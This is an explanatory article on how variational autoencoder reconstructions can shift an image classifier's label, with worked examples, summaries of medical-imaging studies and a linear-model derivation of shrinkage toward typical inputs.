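# When a generative reconstruction changes a classifier's label, and what that does to explanations

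## Classifiers, variational autoencoders and the explanations that combine them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Modern classifiers can have millions of parameters, which makes it hard to tell from the program itself why it made a decision, so researchers have built methods that explain one decision at a time. Many of these methods pass the input through a generative model, a second program that compresses the input and rebuilds it, and then use the rebuilt copy in the explanation. The copy is imperfect, and the classifier sometimes assigns it to a different class from the input.

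Suppose someone writes a 9 with a flattened loop that barely closes, and the classifier correctly labels it 9. The generative model was trained on few nines of that shape, so it rebuilds the digit without the lower edge of the loop. This leaves a bar on top of a slanting stem, which the classifier labels 7. A user who asks why the image counts as a 9 then gets an explanation of a 7, such as a highlighted top bar or a demonstration of what would turn the 7 into a 1. The explanation may be accurate for the rebuilt image, but the user asked about the original.

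### The classifier and its score

The original input is x. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 × 28 pixels, so for these images x is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With two classes, the classifier is a function f that turns x into a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the label depends on which side of a decision threshold the score falls. In *Latent-CF*, Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) trained such a classifier to tell fours from nines, with the threshold at 0.5. A large change in the score leaves the label the same if it doesn't cross the threshold, but a tiny change can switch the label if the score is already close to it. With more classes, the network usually ends in a softmax, a function that produces one probability per class, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest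 probability.

### From autoencoder to variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent code z = E(x). The decoder D expands the code into a full-size reconstruction, x̂ = D(E(x)). Training adjusts both networks to bring x̂ close to x for the images in a training collection. A code of twenty numbers can't record 784 independent brightnesses, so the reconstruction loses part of the image, called the residual, x − x̂. Training doesn't use the classifier. The training error is a sum over pixels, and a pixel that decides the label counts no more than any other.

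A plain autoencoder's decoder may return a blurry image when given a code that no training image produced, such as one picked at random. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, which treats the encoder and decoder as parts of a probability model.

A variational autoencoder assumes that every image arises in two random steps. The first draws a code z from a simple distribution, the prior p(z), and the second draws an image x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on the code. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) in each coordinate of z. The decoder specifies p(x|z). For black-and-white images it outputs the probability of ink at each pixel, and for greyscale images it outputs the average brightness of each pixel. In both cases the output is an expected image, an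 average over the images that the code could stand for.

The encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given x. The exact calculation is intractable, so the encoder outputs an approximation q(z|x), a normal distribution for each coordinate with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). During training, the program samples a code as z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise. Because the noise is separate from the encoder's outputs, gradient-based training can adjust μ and σ. To get the same reconstruction every time, one can omit the noise and set E(x) = μ(x).

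Training maximises the following quantity, added up over the training images:

L(x) = 𝔼[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over codes z drawn from q(z|x). The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. At a pixel where the original has ink, a decoded ink probability of 0.9 contributes log 0.9, about −0.11, and a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.30. The term sums these values over all pixels. For grey images modelled with a bell curve of fixed width at each pixel, the term is the negative squared pixel error, up to constants.

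KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. Here it penalises codes that stray from the prior. Kingma and Welling give its exact value for bell curves:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The sum runs over the coordinates of the code. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the penalty. If it has those values for every image, it also carries no information, because the decoder receives only noise from it. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 units to the penalty, while keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8. So the penalty grows when the encoder places an image far from the centre or places it precisely.

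The two terms conflict, but the balance between them isn't arbitrary, because L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The same two researchers show this in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), where the gap between L(x) and log p(x) equals the divergence between the encoder's approximation and the exact distribution over codes. Raising L therefore tends to improve the decoder as a model of the data and the encoder as the decoder's inverse. It also organises the codes around the prior, so a small step from one code is more likely to give another plausible image. The drawback is a bias towards typical inputs, those with features common in the training data, at the expense of unusual ones.

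### Counterfactual explanations and attributions

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives a different prediction, used to show what the prediction depends on. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, because a large enough one would flip almost any decision and explain little.

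An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. Suppose the bank adds 0.02 for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.2 for every open loan, and lends at a score of 0.5 or above. An applicant with £30,000 and two open loans scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The counterfactual is the same applicant with an income of £45,000, who would score exactly 0.50 and get the loan. The attribution for the original applicant is +0.60 for income and −0.40 for the loans. In a linear model like this one, the natural attribution for a single case is each feature's weight times its value, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) sets out.

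Those numbers depend on an implicit choice of baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines every contribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For object recognition, the paper uses a black image. The bank's baseline above was an applicant with no income and no loans. If the baseline is instead an applicant who earns £40,000 and has one open loan, its score is 0.60. Income then contributes 0.02 × (30 − 40) = −0.20 and the loans contribute −0.20, which together make up the difference of −0.40 between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Income now lowers the applicant's score instead of raising it, although the applicant and the classifier are the same.

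### Why unrestricted pixel changes fail

A reader can make sense of nearly any change to a loan form, but images are harder because a classifier can respond to changes that a person can't see. An adversarial example is a real input with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye but gets a different label.

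The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network output a chosen label. They found one for every image they tried. Two of their small MNIST networks misclassified fewer than 2% of test digits, but changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced both networks' accuracy on the training images to zero. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size, since random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, caused no errors in either network. Even with noise of 1.0, which made the digits hardly readable, a network classified 51% of them correctly.

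Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving linearly. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of size 0.05, shifting every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the weighted sum increases it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.96. The logistic function, commonly used to convert such sums to values between 0 and 1, can turn that increase into a jump from 0.27 to 0.73. Other researchers dispute that linearity is the main cause, but the calculation shows how invisible changes can add up.

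This is a problem for counterfactual explanations, because they are found in the same way as adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both as one optimisation problem: find an x′ close to x for which f(x′) is close to the desired output. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be. Balasubramanian and colleagues searched directly in pixel space for the change that would move a four or a nine to the decision boundary. The search altered 96.9% of the pixels on average, most of them slightly, and the result looks like the original digit with some speckle.

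The speckle is an accurate explanation of f, since it does change the score. Freiesleben also reports a view on which adversarial examples exploit patterns that are present in the data and predict the class well, but that people don't use. If so, the speckle may be close to what the classifier actually relies on. But it fails as an explanation to show a person. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also argue that generating an explanation and generating an attack are formally equivalent, and that the difference is whether the change means anything to the reader. Freiesleben instead distinguishes the two formally. An adversarial example has to be a misclassification, which a counterfactual need not be, and the two also differ in how strictly they require the closest possible change. In his example, a loan applicant gets her money by declaring two more pets than she owns,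 although her finances haven't changed.

Such changes can, however, contain recognisable features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks brought out distinctive frog-shaped features. This is interesting for the theory of adversarial examples but of limited help to a user, because an average over several networks does not explain the decision of any one of them.

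Wachter and colleagues recognized this difficulty when they proposed counterfactual explanations. They suggested that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close. The problem also arose without images, in their experiment with law-school applicants. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search for the nearest student with an average predicted grade returned race values such as 0.9 and −0.3.

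If a generative model's decoder D mostly produces plausible inputs, a search can stay mostly among them by adjusting the code z and considering only pictures of the form D(z). *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with points on a parabola and a straight decision boundary. An unrestricted search leaves the curve as it heads for the boundary, while a search through the generative model follows the curve until it crosses the boundary. The restricted search cannot show how the classifier behaves away from the curve, but Joshi and colleagues accept this because they want to know how the classifier treats inputs that could really occur. The restriction also applies to the first picture in the search. Unless the decoder can reproduce x exactly, the search has to start from the reconstruction x̂ instead.

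### Where the reconstruction enters an explanation

A search can start from the reconstruction. The method encodes x, so the first image the classifier scores is x̂. With the flattened 9, the classifier already labels that image a 7. If the user wanted to know what would turn the 9 into a 7, the search would end before making any edits, and the "change" shown would be only reconstruction error.

The reconstruction can also be shown to the user, either in place of the original or, after an edit to its code, as the counterfactual. An edited picture D(z′) combines the effect of the edit with the losses from decoding, and nothing in the picture distinguishes the two.

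Finally, it can be the reference from which an explanation measures differences. Many explanations of images come with a map of what changed, and the map depends on the picture that the method subtracts:

D(z′) − x = (D(z′) − x̂) + (x̂ − x)

Subtracting the original gives the whole right-hand side, so the map shows the decoder's losses as part of the edit. Subtracting x̂ leaves only the first bracket, which isolates the edit, but the edited picture is the reconstruction, which the classifier may have put in a different class from the original. As with the bank's two baselines, both results are correct but measure different things. A method can also use both images. Joshi and colleagues, for example, start their search from the original's code, and therefore from its reconstruction, but measure distance from the original.

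## What counts as a changed label, and how far predictions move

Swapping the original for its reconstruction does the most damage when the two belong to different classes. A classifier and a person may disagree about whether they do. The classifier may give different labels to two pictures that look alike to a person, or the same label to two that a person would tell apart, so the classifier's judgement and the person's need separate names.

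### Definitions

A predicted-label change occurs when h(x) ≠ h(x̂), where h(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to the input x and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. A program can check every input for this change by running the classifier twice, without human judgement.

A true-label change occurs when a competent human would assign different classes to x and x̂. The person has to choose from the same list of classes as the classifier and judge each picture without seeing the other. Someone who saw the flattened 9 next to its reconstruction would recognise the handwriting and might therefore call both a 9. The definition concerns the picture, not the thing in it. When an autoencoder blurs a scan, the tumour and the patient's record stay the same, but a radiologist may no longer be able to see the tumour, so the true label may change.

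The score gap is f(x) − f(x̂), which is positive when the reconstruction scores lower. With more than two classes, the natural choice is the score for the class that the original received. With two classes, the label changes exactly when the threshold falls between the two scores. For a threshold t and a positive gap g, the images that change class are those with

t ≤ f(x) < t + g

If the threshold is 0.5 and reconstruction lowers the score by 0.12, an image that scored 0.55 drops to 0.43 and changes class, while one that scored 0.95 drops to 0.83 and keeps its label. With several classes, the label stays the same if every score moves by less than half the top class's lead over the runner-up. Softmax outputs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have a lead of 0.05, so the top two classes switch order if the first score falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.03.

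These definitions apply to a variational autoencoder only when its sampling noise is switched off, because two noisy reconstructions of the same input might get different labels.

### Four combinations

Suppose the classifier correctly labels a handwritten 9, and an autoencoder then reconstructs it. In the best case, the reconstruction is slightly blurred, and both the classifier and a person still call it a 9. Methods that work from reconstructions rely on this outcome, but it doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If the classifier's score for 9 drops from 0.98 to 0.60, a counterfactual search from the reconstruction starts much closer to the decision boundary than one from the original would, and will probably report a smaller change than the original needs.

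Now suppose the reconstruction has a faint grey smear beside the stem. A person still sees a 9, but the classifier outputs 4, so only the predicted label has changed, and looking at the reconstruction won't reveal the problem. The adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues show that a change this slight can be enough, although random noise of similar size caused no errors in their networks. Reconstruction error isn't chosen to fool the classifier, but it is more systematic than random noise, because an autoencoder tends to lose the same kinds of detail each time and the classifier may depend on them.

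Conversely, the reconstruction may open the loop so far that a person sees a 7 while the classifier still outputs 9, perhaps because its score depends mostly on the stem. A program that compares predicted labels won't detect this, so the user gets an explanation of a 9 illustrated with what looks like a 7. The mismatch shows that the closed loop matters less to the classifier's output than to a person's judgement, but a user who sees only the reconstruction can't work that out.

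When the flattened 9 turned into a 7, the true label and the classifier's label both changed. The classifier is right about both pictures, and the autoencoder made the error. A better classifier wouldn't help, since one that always agreed with a competent human would change its label whenever the true label changed. With more than two classes, the two labels can also change to different classes, as when a person sees a 7 but the classifier outputs 1.

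A count of predicted-label changes therefore includes both invisible smears and real alterations of the digit. To separate them, people would have to label the reconstructions, which takes far more work than running a classifier twice. The counts below come from classifiers alone.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Some digits have no clear true label. If six out of ten people call a digit a 9 and four call it a 4, "a competent human" could give either answer. A majority vote produces a definite label, so if nine of the ten call the reconstruction a 4, the true label has changed. But if six had called the original a 4, the majority would be the same before and after, even though the autoencoder had removed nearly all the ambiguity. Reporting the vote shares is more informative, and they are the human counterpart of the classifier's score gap. Predicted labels have a similar problem,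 since a score that slips from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but indicates very little about the picture.

A change to a small lesion is harder to judge, because the picture can look right while the one detail that decides the class is missing. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) reconstructed CT slices of vertebrae, each 96 × 96 pixels. Their own model, a diffusion autoencoder, reproduced the images more closely than StyleGAN2, an image generator that they paired with a separate encoder. StyleGAN2's reconstruction of a fractured vertebra resembled the original overall but had mostly lost the cavity left by the fracture. A radiologist who saw only that reconstruction might well call the vertebra intact, in which case a small patch of pixels would have changed the true label.

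A classifier's label for the same picture depends on which features it uses. If it relies on the cavity, its label changes too. If it relies on the collapsed height of the vertebra, which radiologists use to grade these fractures, it may still output "fractured". The two labels then agree, but no explanation built on the reconstruction can point to the cavity, because it is no longer there.

In the last case, the reconstruction changes a wrong label to the correct one, which hides the classifier's mistake. Suppose the classifier mislabels an oddly written 9 as a 4. The autoencoder rebuilds it as a more ordinary 9, which the classifier labels correctly. Corrections like this raise accuracy over a whole test set, but a user who wants to know why the classifier output 4 gets an explanation of why it outputs 9 for a different picture. Mistakes are often the decisions that people want explained.

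Researchers who defend classifiers against attacks want this correction. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) defines a purifier as a program that restores an attacked image to the class of the clean original and leaves the class of clean images unchanged. An autoencoder that did this perfectly would be an excellent defence, but it would be useless for explaining how the attack worked.

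### Chest X-rays in 2021

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), by Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, is mainly about making counterfactuals by editing an autoencoder's code, but an appendix gives an early direct measurement of the score gap. They used three existing chest X-ray classifiers with the same architecture but different training data. XRV-all was trained on seven X-ray datasets, while XRV-mimic_ch and jfhealthcare were each trained on one. The autoencoder compressed each X-ray into 4,608 numbers. For each classifier and disease, the researchers scored 500 images with the disease and 500 without it, passed them through the autoencoder without editing the code, and scored them again.

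On average, scores fell by 0.12 for images with the disease and by 0.04 for images without it. The averages conceal large differences between classifiers, as these rows show:

| Classifier and finding | Mean score with the disease, original → reconstruction | Mean score without it, original → reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| XRV-all, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.22 |
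| XRV-all, mass | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
| XRV-mimic_ch, lung opacity | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| jfhealthcare, cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| jfhealthcare, effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes some of the features that cause high scores. This fits the larger drop for diseased images, which have more such features to lose, but not the jfhealthcare classifier's scores for disease-free images, which rose for all three diseases tested with that classifier. Losing signs of disease can't make a healthy chest look more diseased, so the reconstructions must also have contained something that raised the scores, possibly blur.

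The difference affects whether a new threshold can correct the problem. For atelectasis, XRV-all's scores fell by about the same amount for images with and without the disease. The two groups stayed almost as far apart (0.12 on the originals and 0.10 on the reconstructions), so a lower threshold would correct most of the problem. For effusion, jfhealthcare's groups were 0.36 apart on the originals but only 0.10 apart on the reconstructions, and no new threshold can restore that separation.

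The researchers had calibrated the classifiers so that 0.5 divided negative from positive predictions. In 8 of the 14 rows for diseased images, the mean started above 0.5 and ended below it. The table doesn't give the share of images that crossed 0.5, and the means don't show whether most of them did. In the row for masses, for example, the mean fell from 0.61 to 0.49. If all 500 images had scored 0.61 and dropped to 0.49, all would have changed class. If half had scored 0.95 and half 0.27, and each had dropped by 0.12, the means would have been the same but no image would have changed class.

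The autoencoder also lacked a variational penalty on its codes. The researchers had tuned its code size to represent the diseases in the table, and they expected the autoencoder to do worse on others. These five-year-old results are best read as early evidence that an unedited reconstruction can move a score a long way, and they don't give a rate for current models.

### Mammograms in 2026

Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, counted label changes. They trained classifiers on mammogram crops centred on a lesion, froze them, and compared the labels the classifiers gave 520 test crops with the labels they gave the reconstructions. One classifier distinguished masses from calcifications (calcium deposits), and two more, one for each lesion type, distinguished benign from malignant lesions. Two of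 the three reconstruction models were autoencoders. The VAE-GAN is a variational autoencoder with additional training that makes its output look realistic, and the VQ-VAE-GAN is the same network with its code restricted to entries from a fixed list.

Reconstructions from both autoencoders had a structural similarity of 0.98 or higher, on a measure that equals 1 for identical images, and a casual viewer would probably take them for the originals. The label for mass or calcification stayed the same in 97.5% of crops after the VAE-GAN and 96.5% after the VQ-VAE-GAN. But the label for benign or malignant stayed the same in only 88.8% and 86.5%, which means it changed in 58 and 70 of the 520 crops.

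Accuracy does not show how many labels changed. Accuracy on benign and malignant lesions was the same before and after reconstruction by the VQ-VAE-GAN, although 70 labels changed. With two classes, every changed label either corrects an error or creates one, so 35 of the changes must have corrected errors and 35 must have created them. For calcifications, the VAE-GAN changed 24 of 249 labels and raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, which works out as 14 corrections and 10 new errors. In these corrections, as with the oddly written 9, the classifier was wrong about the original and right about the reconstruction. However, the reconstruction models received the lesion's class label as an input, which may have steered some reconstructions towards the right answer.

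Bertrand and Cardei consider agreement the least informative of their measures. They give more weight to the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malignant case above a random benign one. For the benign-or-malignant classifiers, the AUC moved by no more than 0.005 with either autoencoder, and they conclude that the changed labels belong to borderline cases. Giving the AUC more weight is reasonable when judging a screening system as a whole, but not when explaining a single decision, because a patient whose label changed from malignant to benign gets an explanation of the wrong diagnosis however well the classifier ranks everybody else. The conclusion about borderline cases is an inference. It is plausible, because the predicted probability of malignancy moved by only about 0.08 on average, but they leave it to future work to test whether the damage is concentrated where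 the classifier is already uncertain.

Score gaps and label changes were only loosely connected in their third model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, redrawing part of the picture. At medium strength, it moved the lesion-type probabilities by 0.30 on average and the malignancy probabilities by 0.22, yet it changed fewer lesion-type labels (31%) than malignancy labels (40%). This is probably because the lesion-type classifier, which was right on 91.5% of the original images, rarely gave a score near its threshold. The malignancy classifiers were right for only 72.7% of masses and 56.2% of calcifications. At the lowest strength, the diffusion model left the AUC intact but still changed 26.5% of the malignancy labels.

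The heat maps showing which image regions influence a classifier also shifted. For the two autoencoders, structural similarity between the maps for originals and reconstructions averaged between 0.59 and 0.76, including the crops whose label changed. A typical variational autoencoder might do worse, because the decoders of these two had a skip connection, which lets image detail bypass the compressed code.

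### The autoencoders inside latent diffusion models

Many current image generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are latent diffusion models. They generate a latent code by removing noise step by step, then decode it into a picture with an autoencoder trained beforehand. An explanation method that edits a real image with one of these models also passes the image through the model's autoencoder. There seems to be no published count of how often a fixed object or disease classifier changes its label between an original image and its reconstruction by one of these autoencoders. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are closely related, but most measure something else.

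Some studies compare overall performance. In *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025) classified patches of bowel tissue into nine types. Accuracy was 96.3% on originals, 96.0% on reconstructions from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3, and 94.4% on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It fell to 89.2% with DC-AE, which compresses much more heavily, and they show an example in which DC-AE altered the contents and structure of cells. *ChannelTok* (2026) reports that a pretrained network's accuracy on reconstructed photographs rises steadily with the length of the code. As the mammograms showed, many labels can change even when accuracy changes little, so these results don't measure how often the labels agree.

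Other studies train new classifiers on the reconstructions. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, did this for four kinds of medical image and five autoencoders, including those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Overall, they found no significant difference from classifiers trained and tested on originals (p = 0.375). With FLUX.2, balanced accuracy on skin lesions was 0.755, against 0.749 for the originals. One combination did noticeably worse. On chest X-rays, the medical autoencoder MedVAE lowered balanced accuracy from 0.263 to 0.205. So the information that separates the classes mostly survives reconstruction, but a new classifier can learn to use that information in its changed form, whereas the classifier a user wants explained is already trained.

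Some evidence suggests that reconstruction changes the fine detail in photographs, which could be a problem for any fixed classifier that depends on that detail. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) describes classifiers trained on reconstructed photographs and tested on real ones. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70% with the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX. When classification relied only on fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37.5%.

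The closest thing to an agreement rate comes from reading text. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 words and kept only words that a fixed recognition program had read correctly in the original. The share of words that it still reads correctly after reconstruction is therefore a rate of unchanged predictions. Resizing an image to suit the autoencoder also costs some legibility, so they measured that separately:

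| | All words, 256 × 256 pixels | Small words, 256 × 256 | All words, 1024 × 1024 | Small words, 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 93.0% | 86.1% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| SDXL | 34.2% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 31.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 67.0% | 36.3% | 89.7% | 74.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 75.9% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.7% |

Newer autoencoders do better. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports 83.8% of all words and 67.3% of small words for FLUX.2 on the same benchmark. Its figures for FLUX.1, 76.6% and 52.1%, are close to those of Wu and colleagues at 256 × 256 pixels, so the comparison is probably fair.

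Reading words is a strict test because one wrong letter, or even a capital instead of a lowercase letter, counts as a changed prediction. A photograph of a dog can lose far more detail and still be labeled "dog". The rates for text therefore probably overstate how often ordinary object labels change, but they may be closer to the rates for classes that depend on a few pixels, such as a hairline fracture.

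## Why a variational autoencoder makes unusual inputs more typical

A variational autoencoder tends to drop features that few training images have and replace them with common ones, so a flattened 9 can be reconstructed as a 7. Four causes contribute: the code is short, the pixel error favours averages, rare images have little influence on training, and the KL penalty pulls codes towards the prior. These usually act together, but a change to the model can remove one and leave the others.

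### Four causes

Images of digits differ in features such as stroke thickness, slant, and whether loops are open or closed. Each such pattern of pixel changes is a direction of variation, and its variance measures how much the images in a collection differ along it. If the encoder and decoder are linear, a code of twenty numbers can record twenty directions. Leaving out a direction adds its variance to the average squared error, so training keeps the twenty with the highest variance. A detail that distinguishes a few unusual images usually has low variance, so it is among the first to be discarded. This also happens in a plain autoencoder, because it results from the length of the code alone.

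The second cause is the averaging in the decoder. Different images can share nearly the same code, and the decoder has to return one picture for all of them. Suppose 95 sevens and 5 flattened nines end up at the same code. A pixel on the lower edge of the loop has brightness 1 in the nines and 0 in the sevens. If the decoder outputs brightness c, the average squared error at that pixel is

0.05(1 − c)² + 0.95c²

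which is lowest at c = 0.05. All hundred images, including the nines, come back with an almost invisible edge. Drawing the edge fully would raise the error from 0.0475 to 0.95. A decoder that outputs ink probabilities ends up at the same value, because 5% of the images with this code have ink there.

A longer code could separate the nines from the sevens, but training uses the extra capacity for whatever lowers the total error most. Suppose 30 of MNIST's 60,000 training images are flattened nines, and drawing their loops correctly would reduce squared error by 8 units per image, or 240 in all. If the same capacity could instead capture the slant of 6,000 ordinary nines and reduce the error by 0.5 units on each, the total reduction would be 3,000. Training would therefore use the capacity for the slant, even though the reduction per image would be sixteen times larger for the flattened nines.

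The KL penalty would pull images towards the average even if the code had enough dimensions to represent every direction in which the images vary. Moving an extreme image's code slightly towards the centre of the prior lowers the penalty and makes the reconstruction slightly less extreme. In a linear model, the size of this effect has an exact formula.

### The shrinkage formula

Take data with mean zero and variance λ along one direction, and let x be an image's coordinate in that direction. The encoder produces the code z = vx + τε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the decoder outputs wz. The decoder also assumes that real images scatter around its output with a fixed variance σ². (In the earlier description of the encoder, σ² was the spread of the code, which is τ² here.) Many implementations multiply the KL penalty by a weight β, and β = 1 gives the standard variational autoencoder.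 Averaged over the data, the quantity to minimise is then, up to constants,

[λ(1 − wv)² + w²τ²] / 2σ² + (β/2)(λv² + τ² − 1 − log τ²)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the weighted KL penalty. Setting the derivatives with respect to v and τ² to zero gives the best encoder for a given decoder:

v = w / (w² + βσ²)  and  τ² = βσ² / (w² + βσ²)

Doing the same for w gives w² + βσ² = λ, unless w is zero. So w² = λ − βσ² and v = w/λ. With the sampling noise switched off, the reconstruction is

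x̂ = wvx = (1 − βσ²/λ) x

For β = 1, the factor is 1 − σ²/λ. If βσ² is larger than λ, the formula gives a negative factor, which is impossible because w² would have to be negative. The best choice is then w = 0, and the reconstruction has the average value in that direction for every input.

A larger w would let the decoder undo the shrinkage, but it would also amplify the noise τε in the code. The chosen w balances these two effects.

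The same arithmetic applies to an exam on which scores reflect both ability and luck. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance, the best linear estimate of ability for a student who scored 20 points above average is 16 points above average. In the model, σ² corresponds to the variance from luck. When images vary little along a direction, the model treats most of an image's deviation along it as noise, and the reconstruction removes that part.

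By the same formula, how much of a feature the reconstruction keeps depends on how common the feature is, as well as on its size. Suppose one image in ten has a feature that moves it 5 units along some direction, while the others don't move. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25, so with σ² = 0.5 and β = 1 the reconstruction keeps 78% of each deviation from the mean. If only one image in a hundred has the same 5-unit feature, the variance is about 0.25, which is less than σ², and the reconstruction erases the feature.

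*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proved that the best linear variational autoencoder coincides with probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical model that describes data by their directions of highest variance plus noise. This affects how much of the shrinkage to attribute to the KL penalty. The classical model has no approximate encoder, and its exact distribution over codes has the same mean as the encoder's. So for β = 1, the shrinkage is the correct inference given the prior and the noise level, and a more accurate encoder wouldn't remove it. If the lost part is noise, the reconstruction improves on the original. The shrinkage becomes a problem when the classifier uses what the model treats as noise.

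Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived the optimum for any β. In their solution, a short code removes the weakest directions and leaves the others at full strength, whereas the penalty removes the weakest directions and also shrinks the rest. When the decoder noise is fixed, β and σ² matter only through their product, so doubling β has the same effect on the reconstruction as doubling the assumed noise variance σ².

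Collapse means that part of the code carries no information. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) derives a threshold for collapse by analysing the course of training instead of its optimum. Above a certain β, the state in which the code carries no information is stable, so training that comes close to that state settles there.

Wang and Ziyin also compared their theory with nonlinear networks trained on MNIST. With σ² = 1, a common choice, the theory predicts that the five strongest directions collapse when β reaches 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. Because σ² is 1, these thresholds equal the directions' variances, so at β = 1 the linear formula keeps 80% of a deviation along the strongest direction and 61% along the fifth. Wang and Ziyin gave their networks a code of five numbers and raised β past each threshold in turn. The generated digits became blurrier and more alike until, at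 complete collapse, the networks produced a single constant image. These digits were newly generated, not reconstructed from real ones, so they support the predicted loss of variety but don't test the shrinkage factor for individual images.

Training can also adjust the decoder noise σ². Lucas and colleagues show that in the linear model, its best value is the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out. A shorter code therefore discards more directions and also raises the noise estimate, which shrinks the remaining directions more.

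### Two points with the same score

A small example shows how shrinkage changes a label. The data have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1. The classifier computes the score s = x₂ − 0.5x₁ and labels a point positive if the score is above 0.5. The points A = (1, 1.6) and B = (−1, 0.6) both score 1.1, so the classifier labels both positive.

A is more unusual than B. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the spread in each direction, is x₁²/4 + x₂² here. It is 2.81 for A and 0.61 for B. The difference comes from x₂, where A lies 1.6 standard deviations from the mean.

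With σ² = 0.5 and a code of two numbers, the reconstruction multiplies x₁ by 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875 and x₂ by 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. With β = 2, the factors fall to 0.75 and 0.

| | Original and score | Reconstruction and score, β = 1 | Reconstruction and score, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1.6), 1.1 | (0.875, 0.8), 0.3625 | (0.75, 0), −0.375 |
| B | (−1, 0.6), 1.1 | (−0.875, 0.3), 0.7375 | (−0.75, 0), 0.375 |

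At β = 1, A changes class and B doesn't. A's positive label depends entirely on x₂, which adds 1.6 to the score while x₁ subtracts 0.5. Halving x₂ lowers the score enough to change the label. B gets 0.6 from x₂ and 0.5 from x₁, and the reconstruction preserves almost all of the contribution from x₁. At β = 2, the reconstruction has no information about x₂, and both points change class.

A one-number code with learned noise gives the same reconstructions as β = 2. The code stores x₁ but not x₂, so the noise estimate equals the variance of x₂, which is 1, and the factor for x₁ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A plain autoencoder with a one-number code would turn A into (1, 0), and with a two-number code it could reproduce both points exactly. All of the change at β = 1 in the table therefore comes from the penalty, not from the size of the code.

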